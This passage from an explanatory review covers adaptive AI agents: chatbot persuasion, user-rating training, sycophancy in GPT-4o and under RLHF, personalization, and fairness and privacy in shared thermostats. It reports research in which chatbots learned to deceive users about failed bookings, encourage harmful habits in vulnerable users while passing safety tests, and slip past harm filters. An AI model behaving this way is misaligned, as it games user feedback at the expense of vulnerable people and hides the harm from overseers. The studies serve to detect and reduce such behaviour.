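*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to Bob's situation. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against, and reported more trust in AI. An agent that learned from such ratings would have been rewarded for misleading them. Unlike the believer in the example, these participants' beliefs changed back when they received a correction.

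### Influence that people want

Some agents would be pointless if they couldn't influence their users, because people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot to change. Exoskeleton wearers also end up wanting a stronger push after a week of practice. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, for example about fairness or smoking. They argue that developers should regulate how preferences change instead of trying to keep them fixed.

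Kanwal and Tran propose that a person's values should develop coherently, with the person's endorsement on reflection, on the basis of sound knowledge, within limits against manipulation, and in a way that leaves the person more capable. Endorsement alone is not enough, because Bob the believer would endorse what happened to him, and final reward fails for the same reason. The requirement of sound knowledge separates Bob from Diana, because his change depends on false claims, while nudging her to exercise need not involve any. Bob and Diana have identical scores, so this requirement can separate them only by using information that the scores leave out.

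In other proposals, how a change came about also matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if it comes from considering all the information, and perhaps ignore it otherwise. An agent that tracks drift would then need information about why a preference changed as well as how much, and a record of choices rarely includes the reason.

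Experiments with real people suggest that requiring chatbots to be accurate would block much of their harmful influence and little of their useful influence. When Costello and colleagues instructed the chatbot to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes chatbots effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot not told to persuade still lowered belief by about 12 points, and of the changes tested, only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect.

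Disclosure is another possible test, on the principle that legitimate influence should still work when the person knows about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who saw the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before the conversation were less persuaded on all 60 political issues, while a simple label had only a small effect. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI had been especially persuasive. A weaker effect after disclosure doesn't prove that the influence was improper, though, because people may also discount good arguments from someone who admits to trying to persuade them.

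Accuracy and disclosure don't help much with an agent that makes no claims. A video feed can narrow someone's interests using only truthful videos, and a thermostat can accustom a household to colder rooms without displaying any message. A designer could give a randomly chosen group of users a version that doesn't adapt, then compare how their preferences and those of other users develop. That would measure the agent's influence, but people would still have to judge whether they wanted that influence.

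## Whether learning from users' ratings singles out vulnerable people

Training on users' ratings can produce an agent that treats a few people badly and everyone else well, which a comparison between groups of users can miss. Most people who ask a chatbot for help with their drinking would rate a reply that encouraged them to drink poorly, but someone looking for permission might give it a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call a user *gameable* if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The influence incentives in the previous section came from changing what a person wants, but a chatbot can exploit gameable users without changing them, because they already give harmful replies good ratings.

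### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They then trained it on feedback from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a problem such as gambling, smoking or violent anger | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
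| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks, so that more users take the step |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

A second language model acted as the rater. It read the conversation and a short description of what the user wanted, then scored the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations, labelled the best-rated sixteenth "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and adjusted the chatbot to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Each conversation started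 from a different one of about 128,000 openings, so the chatbot couldn't memorize which replies had worked.

In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the trained chatbot suggests taking a break from it. In another, the chatbot fails to book a couple's anniversary dinner but congratulates them on the reservation as if it had been made.

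### Finding the two per cent

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink or steal, so the researchers divided the users in that setting into gameable users and others. For a gameable user with a spending problem, they told the rating model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". For other users, they told the model that the user wanted the chatbot to advise against overspending. The chatbot couldn't see these instructions, but it did see notes about each user, like the memories a commercial assistant stores. The notes described gameable users as easily led and the others as independent.

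Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behave harmfully toward them, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as their share shrank.

One comparison used two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. Both versions had the same history and the same message, but the notes about him differed. The chatbot offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as receptive to feedback. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

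A short calculation shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose a sensible reply earns a rating of 8 from an ordinary user and 3 from a gameable one, while a harmful reply earns 2 and 9. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sensible reply to everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90 |
| Harmful reply to everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
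| Harmful reply to gameable users only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

A policy that ignores who the user is can only mix the first two rows, so it averages at most 7.90. Telling users apart adds 0.12, which is the share of gameable users multiplied by the 6 extra points they give a harmful reply. The gain shrinks with that share but stays above zero as long as any users are gameable. To a developer watching the average, it would look like a 1.5% improvement in user satisfaction.

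Training may have been able to find such a small gain because each round used only the examples with the most extreme ratings. At the start, the chatbot gave everyone sensible replies, which gameable users disliked. If their ratings were the lowest of all, these users could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-down examples, despite being only 2% of users. A real service could have a similar bias if people with strong reactions rate replies more often.

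Targeting also depends on how reliably the chatbot can identify gameable users. With the ratings above, a harmful reply has a higher expected rating than a sensible one only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose 95% of gameable users mention that they trust the chatbot completely. If 1% of other users also say this, a user who says it has a 66% chance of being gameable, so the harmful reply has the higher expected rating. If 5% of other users say it, the chance is only 28%, and the sensible reply has the higher expected rating. More information about each user therefore increases the ratings a chatbot can gain by targeting.

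A chatbot can learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In one test, half the users were gameable and the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. In another version there were no notes and both groups began with the same messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so about a fifth of the harmful conversations were with people who would have rated harmful replies poorly. Deleting stored memories would not have prevented this behaviour, because the chatbot had no notes to rely on.

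### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users inappropriately. These tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, or praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. They also tested for toxicity by having the models complete unfinished sentences. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as before training.

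The standard tests probably missed the harmful behaviour because they lack the cues that the chatbots had learned to respond to. The behaviour being confined to the training situations is not the whole explanation, since a chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. Random checks of real conversations can also miss the behaviour. If 2% of users are gameable, a sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them.

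Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. The researchers asked the chatbot to write down its motives before replying, and it nearly always found a justification for the harmful advice. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, yet the chatbot recommended it in 19 of 20 replies. Some of its written reasoning mentioned exploiting the user's dependence, but this is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy because such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

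### How far the simulations can be trusted

The simulated users were gameable because the researchers had told the rating model what these users wanted. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit gameable people if they exist, but not how common they are. Some settings also made harmful behavior unusually rewarding. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot's instructions stated that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. In the advice setting, every user who took the risky step had a good experience.

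The main model was small even by 2024 standards, but the researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to Llama. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

They did not test real users, since repeatedly deploying a chatbot like this would be costly and ethically difficult. The closest evidence they cite from people is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince people that wrong answers were right. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. These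 cases are a reason for concern, but there are too few to show that the training caused them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product involved GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

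OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

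Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. As in the calculation above, a rise in average approval hid a harmful change.

This case shows that a large commercial model can become harmfully agreeable after training that includes user ratings. It doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour. The company said stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly. The update also combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

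### How preference training amplifies agreement

In February 2026, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high score from a reward model while staying close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each reply y changes as follows:

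new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β·r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward, and β determines how strongly training favours high rewards. This β is different from the one in the noisy-choice model. Agreement with false claims becomes more common if replies that agree with them have a higher average exp(β·r) than replies that correct them.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 41% with β = 1, 54% with β = 2 and 76% with β = 4. If the chatbot had agreed only 1% of the time before training, the rate would reach just 7% even with β = 4. The same reward difference therefore raises agreement by far fewer percentage points when the model already assigns a high probability to correcting the user.

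The bias in the reward model can come from the people who compare replies. Shapira and colleagues show that the important quantity is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, which can differ from how often they prefer agreement overall. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They prefer it in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09. Mild training would then make the chatbot agree less, because a few strong rejections of harmful agreement can outweigh many slight preferences for it.

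To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. A language model wrote 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the rest. Preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on the question.

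Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the reply should correct. They did not test this, but if they are right, it would be a reason to trust users' ratings less than those of independent raters.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study from October, measured how much more often real people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models' replies. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which includes raters from five countries. In many cases agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

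The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the suspicion about people rating replies to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and questions. Together with the reward-model results, these figures suggest that human feedback favours harmful agreement only in particular situations.

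Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model turn each into grading instructions. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that emphasized either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the values, 36.9% with their opposites, and 37.9% with neutral instructions. The gap between the values and their opposites was still growing when training stopped, but the researchers had chosen the values to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

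### What a user profile adds

Commercial assistants increasingly receive a profile of the user or memories of past conversations along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this added context affected 14 models, using 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase occurred in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. It was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

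A profile of someone else made little difference to inappropriate agreement, and a long, unrelated conversation about science, mathematics and coding reduced it by 1.45 points. Placing that conversation between the matching profile and the message limited the increase to 2.42 points. Long conversations in a user's voice raised agreement by about 2 points, even when the user was someone else.

The tone of the message mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Tone therefore gives a chatbot a visible cue about who might respond to a correction with a poor rating, though this doesn't make those users gameable in the sense used by Williams and colleagues.

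Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, reported much larger effects in August. They tested 13 models with a profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. Averaging their published scores across the models gives these results, where higher is better:

| Score out of 100 | Neither | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
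| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The 62-point drop in the last row is about nine times the increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, mostly because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted any drift towards the user's preferences, including drift that users may find helpful, so the Meta study is the better guide to how much harmful agreement a profile adds. The result in the first row is also partly automatic, because a model that knows nothing about a user has no personal details to mention.

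Personalization did little harm in some cases. With memories but no profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher on resisting sycophancy than with no information (52.1 compared with 49.0), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored slightly lower (98.4 compared with 99.8). GPT-5.4-mini almost always avoided irrelevant personal details, even with both memories and a profile.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the models were responding to particular kinds of people. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies and repeated them under 20 personalization conditions. The model was sycophantic in general in 57.8% of cases, and its sycophancy depended on the specific profile in only 5.5%. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of replies switched sides. These models seem to follow whatever preference a profile states, which is evidence against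 the idea that current assistants already single out vulnerable people. But the study used synthetic tests and did not train any model on users' ratings, and it was training on ratings that produced the targeting in the simulations.

### What reduces the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

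The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This worked better in the therapy and political settings, where harmful replies were obvious, than in the booking and advice settings, where much of the harm remained. One booking chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users towards other dates or destinations, which still hid the error. The researchers had told the second model that hiding errors was deceptive, but it missed these subtler replies. A chatbot trained with such a filter can learn to cause only the kinds of harm that the filter misses.

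Independent raters offer some protection because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on most raters, but it can't tailor them to one person. But independent raters can't report what an individual user wants, which is why developers collect user feedback. The fixed limits described earlier are another option, though a limit that a company applies only through training could fail as the safety examples did.

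Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example where agreement scored 0.5 higher, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the rate of agreement at its original 30%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several replies. The method depends on detecting agreement reliably, and a chatbot could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

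Other remedies apply after training. Wang and colleagues asked models to consider whether they needed the user's information before answering. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. It worked less well against sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, far below the 99.5 it achieved without user information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction. In their tests, that would have avoided an average increase of about seven points, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from identifying gameable users during the conversation.

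After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if trial users liked the model. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and add more personalization features. Long-term ratings should help users who later regret the advice they received, but would do less for someone who stays grateful to a chatbot that encourages a harmful habit.

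Developers can also test for targeting directly by sending the same message from two users who differ in one trait, as in the comparison of the two Mateos. Choosing the trait is difficult because the chatbot may have learned to respond to something as arbitrary as a favourite colour. A developer could instead look for replies that users rated highly but independent reviewers considered harmful, and check what those users have in common. That would require reviewers to read some of the most private conversations on the service.

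## What adapting to one person costs others and reveals

A chatbot can give each user a different answer, but a thermostat sets one temperature for everyone in the house, so adapting to one occupant can make another less comfortable. Well-adapted settings also change with what a person is doing, so anyone who sees the settings can learn something about that person's day.

### One temperature for several people

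In FaiR-IoT, each occupant has a personal learning agent (with a Governor to adjust its timing), and each agent proposes a temperature. A further agent, the Mediator, combines the proposals:

setting = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₙ·aₙ

Here aᵢ is the temperature proposed for occupant i, and wᵢ is that occupant's weight. The weights are multiples of 0.2 and add up to 1, so three occupants have 21 possible combinations. The Mediator is also a Q-learner. Its state is the current combination, its actions are changes to any other combination, and its reward is the resulting change in the occupants' combined comfort. It also sends the final setting to the personal agents. Without that information, they would credit the result to the wrong action, like an agent behind a shield.

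Suppose Ines wants 20 degrees and is home for 14 hours a day, while Karl wants 24 and is home for 6. Each scores an hour at their preferred temperature as 1 and takes off 0.25 for every degree away from it. If Ines has weight w, the setting is 24 − 4w, and the average score over their 20 hours at home is

(14·w + 6·(1 − w)) / 20 = 0.3 + 0.4·w

This is highest at w = 1, where Ines always gets her temperature and Karl never gets his. The result would be the same if she were home only an hour longer than Karl, so a small difference between people can permanently favour one of them. The result depends on every degree of discomfort counting equally. If discomfort grew with the square of the distance, the best weight for Ines would be 0.7.

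Elmalaki found the same extreme result in a simulated house with three occupants. After about 3,000 iterations, the Mediator gave all the weight to the third occupant, and an exhaustive search confirmed that this produced the highest combined comfort. This was probably because the third occupant spent the most time at home.

To prevent this, Elmalaki keeps a running score of each occupant's influence:

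u = (1/t) · Σ (j/t)·wⱼ

where wⱼ is the occupant's weight at step j and t is the current step, so recent weights count for more. The measure of unfairness is the *coefficient of variation*, cv, which is the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean. It is 0 if everyone has had equal influence. With two people, it is 1.41 if one of them has had all of it. The Mediator's reward then becomes

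(1 − ζ) · (gain in comfort) + ζ · (fall in cv)

where ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts.

Suppose Ines has had all the weight for nine days, and on the tenth the Mediator gives it all to Karl. The comfort score falls from 0.70 to 0.30, and cv falls from 1.41 to 0.90. With ζ = 0, the reward is −0.40 and the Mediator learns to avoid the switch. With ζ = 0.5, the reward is −0.20 + 0.26 = 0.06, so the switch is worthwhile.

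With ζ = 0.5 in the simulated house, the Mediator kept moving between six combinations of weights, each favouring different occupants. The coefficient of variation fell by a factor of about 30, but combined comfort no longer reached its maximum. For Ines and Karl, equal treatment would reduce the average score from 0.70 to 0.50. By choosing ζ, the designer makes a value judgement about whether equal treatment is worth that loss.

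Elmalaki also compared the whole system with thermostats fixed at about 21 and 24 degrees, and the system performed 42% and 59% better, respectively. It used those same two temperatures most of the time, so the benefit came mainly from switching between them at the right moments.

### Counting discomfort instead of influence

Giving people equal influence doesn't make them equally comfortable. If two people want 20 degrees and a third wants 26, weighting them equally sets the temperature to 22. The first two end up 2 degrees from what they wanted and the third 4 degrees, yet cv is zero. Two systems from 2023 therefore track how well each person's wishes have been met.

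*FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) counts how often the setting has and has not been within about 1.4 degrees of what each person wanted. The system finds the person whose record differs most from the others', for better or worse. A learner dedicated to that person then raises, lowers or keeps their weight until someone else's record stands out more. Dividing the task this way helped because a single learner handling everyone at once gave unstable results.

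The team simulated three people in separate rooms with one heating system. FAIRO took about 42 simulated days to settle. The table compares how often each room was satisfied after that with the results of two simple rules:

| Method | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Taking turns | 75% | 79% | 70% |
| Averaging everyone's preference | 45% | 51% | 49% |

FAIRO made the rooms almost equal, but even the worst-off room under turn-taking was satisfied more often than the best-off room under FAIRO. Averaging did worst because a compromise can be too far from what anyone wants.

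Turn-taking probably looks better here than it would in a real house. It changed the temperature setting every six minutes, faster than a building can heat or cool, and the satisfaction score is based on the setting rather than the room's actual temperature. Predicted thermal comfort also varied more under turn-taking than under FAIRO in all three rooms.

In a second simulation, in which three households shared a limited water supply, fairness did not lower the average. Under FAIRO, each household had at least 80% of the water it needed about 54% of the time. When households took turns, that figure ranged from 46% to 60% across households, and the average was slightly lower.

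Zhao and Elmalaki (2023), in *FinA*, measure the harm to each person directly, as the distance between the setting and what that person wanted. They cite the finding from psychology that losses can feel about twice as strong as equal gains. One of their five formulas chooses the temperature T that minimizes

the largest value of uₙ + vₙ(T) over all occupants n

where uₙ is person n's accumulated discomfort and vₙ(T) is the discomfort that T would add. Suppose Ines has accumulated 1 point and Karl 3. At 23 degrees, Ines adds 3 points and Karl adds 1, so both reach 4, and any other temperature would leave one of them with more. With equal histories, the formula would choose 22. The other formulas look only at the present, or combine present discomfort, past discomfort and a fairness index in different ways.

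In a simulated three-person house, the formula above reduced the coefficient of variation of accumulated discomfort to 0.004, compared with about 0.16 for both averaging and taking turns. Zhao and Elmalaki also report a 66.7% improvement over FaiR-IoT, but they seem to be comparing the spread of discomfort in their system with the spread of weights in FaiR-IoT. Their system also uses only the last ten hours of history, so it would not compensate someone for earlier discomfort.

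These experiments all used simulated people, so they can't show whether a real household would consider the results fair. Real occupants might also exaggerate their preferences. With equal weights, Karl can get his 24 degrees by claiming to want 28. Raters can similarly gain by lying when a reward model ranks answers by Borda count.

### One shared agent or one agent each

FaiR-IoT gives everyone a personal agent but leaves the final decision to the Mediator. Without a mediator, the personal agents have to settle conflicts among themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well current language models do this. The users were simulated and the agents did not learn from them, so the study is about how to organize agents, not how to adapt them.

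The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four settings where people's requests competed for something limited. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, one agent acting for every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in each setting. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when the separate agents could message one another.

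| What users shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Group order or booking | One user's particular request met | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

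The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Agents based on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of individuals.

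When handling group orders, agents often acted before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had it in view in only 47–67%. Some of these requests were health-related, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, when patients gave all the facts in one call, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69.5% of cases with direct messages and 81.0% without them, when they could still coordinate through shared patient notes.

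Several of the problems had simple remedies. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders but prevented agents from checking out until they had read their messages. With this change, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator on the computing budget. Much of the gap seems to come from unclear responsibility and poor procedure, which designers can fix if they control the whole system, but separate assistants made by different companies may have no common lead or rules.

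A higher group score also doesn't necessarily mean a fairer outcome. The computing-budget score adds up the value of everyone's completed jobs, and maximizing a total led the Mediator to favour one occupant. The group orders are better evidence that individuals can lose out, because their score depends on whether one person's request survived.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants shared by several simulated users. When users' instructions conflicted, nearly all the models followed them less accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%. The assistants also had to keep confidential information from users who weren't entitled to it. Over ten rounds of requests, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only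 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the information.

Separate assistants can keep their users' information private from one another, but this makes it harder to treat all users fairly. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao et al., 2026), assistants scheduled meetings without access to one another's calendars. An assistant that stayed silent to protect its user could withhold cost information the others needed to share the burden fairly. FaiR-IoT has the same conflict between privacy and fairness. Its Mediator runs on a remote server and requires the temperature each occupant's agent would choose, which can reveal a lot about that occupant.

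### What the settings give away

Taherisadr and colleagues studied this kind of leak in adaPARL, a system whose learning agent runs on a trusted device in the home. The sensor data never leave the device. The agent sends only its chosen temperature to a remote server, where an eavesdropper can record it. If the agent has learned that the occupant likes 17 degrees when asleep and 22 when doing housework, the eavesdropper can use the recorded settings to work out when the occupant does each.

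The team measured the leak by mutual information, the same quantity it used to judge the speed of learning. For the person's state S and the agent's action A, the formula is

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) · log₂[ p(s, a) / (p(s)·p(a)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. Suppose someone at home is asleep half the time, and the thermostat always sets the temperature to 17 degrees when they are asleep and 22 when they are awake. One reading of the setting then reveals whether they are asleep, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the thermostat uses the same setting throughout, the mutual information is zero, but the temperature is wrong in at least one of the two states. Adapting well to a person therefore tends to leak more information about them.

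The simplest defence is to replace some settings with random ones. If the thermostat replaces half of its settings with a coin flip between 17 and 22, the setting matches the occupant's state 75% of the time, and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits.

However, that figure covers only a single reading. The thermostat in the study could change its setting every six minutes, and people usually sleep for hours. An eavesdropper who took the majority of nine masked readings from one stretch of sleep would be right about 95% of the time. Limiting the mutual information of each reading therefore doesn't limit what a long record reveals, although Taherisadr and colleagues describe mutual information as a bound on what any eavesdropper can infer.

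They tested the leak on a simulated occupant with a moderately regular routine. The eavesdropper had no data on what the occupant was doing and used a clustering method to sort the recorded temperatures into groups. The method found four groups, which matched the simulation's four activities, including being out. It assigned 86% of moments to the right group. The groups had no labels, but someone who knows how people heat their homes could probably work out which one meant the house was empty.

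| Defence | Eavesdropper's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Random masking of half the settings | 65% |
| adaPARL's adaptive penalty | 50% |

Masking half the settings pushed the standard deviation of the occupant's predicted comfort votes above 1, on a scale where −0.5 to 0.5 is comfortable. The adaptive penalty further reduced the accuracy of guessing the occupant's activity, with less discomfort. The paper gives the average improvement in comfort over masking, across three simulated occupants, as 46% in one passage and 43% in another. Even 50% accuracy is a substantial leak, since random guessing among four equally likely activities would be right 25% of the time.

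In a shared house, how much the setting reveals about each occupant also depends on that person's influence over it. When the Mediator gave the third occupant all the weight, the final setting followed that person's activities and revealed almost nothing about the other two, so the most comfortable occupant was also the most exposed. Weighting the occupants more evenly would make it harder to tell whose activity had changed the setting, but an eavesdropper who saw the separate proposals could still track each person.

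### Why the penalty differs from person to person

The adaptive penalty works by changing the agent's reward. As long as mutual information stays below a limit λ, the agent receives its ordinary reward for comfort, R. Above the limit, it receives

(1 − ζ)·R − ζ·I(S; A)

where ζ now sets how much privacy counts. Suppose the occupant's favourite temperature earns a reward of 1, the leak is 1 bit and ζ is 0.6, the value the team chose. Once the leak exceeds the limit, the reward for that temperature falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Other temperatures then start to look better, and the connection between activities and settings weakens.

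The agent sets λ separately for each person because leaks grow at different speeds and reach different levels. Mutual information rises faster for regular occupants than for irregular ones, as in the earlier comparison of learning speeds. The agent fits a curve to the leak so far, estimates its eventual maximum, and sets the limit at 80% of that maximum. It keeps updating the estimate, so the limit can adjust when a person's routine changes.

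If the leak would eventually reach 1.6 bits for one occupant and 1.1 for another, their limits are 1.28 and 0.88. A shared limit of 1.2 would never restrain the second agent, while a very low limit would penalize both agents before they had learned what their occupants liked. The team tested the extreme case, a penalty that applied from the start, and found that it reduced comfort more than the adaptive version, which did 57% better on the same measure.

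The personal limits don't protect everyone equally, though. In this example, the first occupant's agent is allowed to leak almost 50% more than the second's because it would have leaked more without a limit. Someone with a highly revealing routine might want a stricter limit than average.

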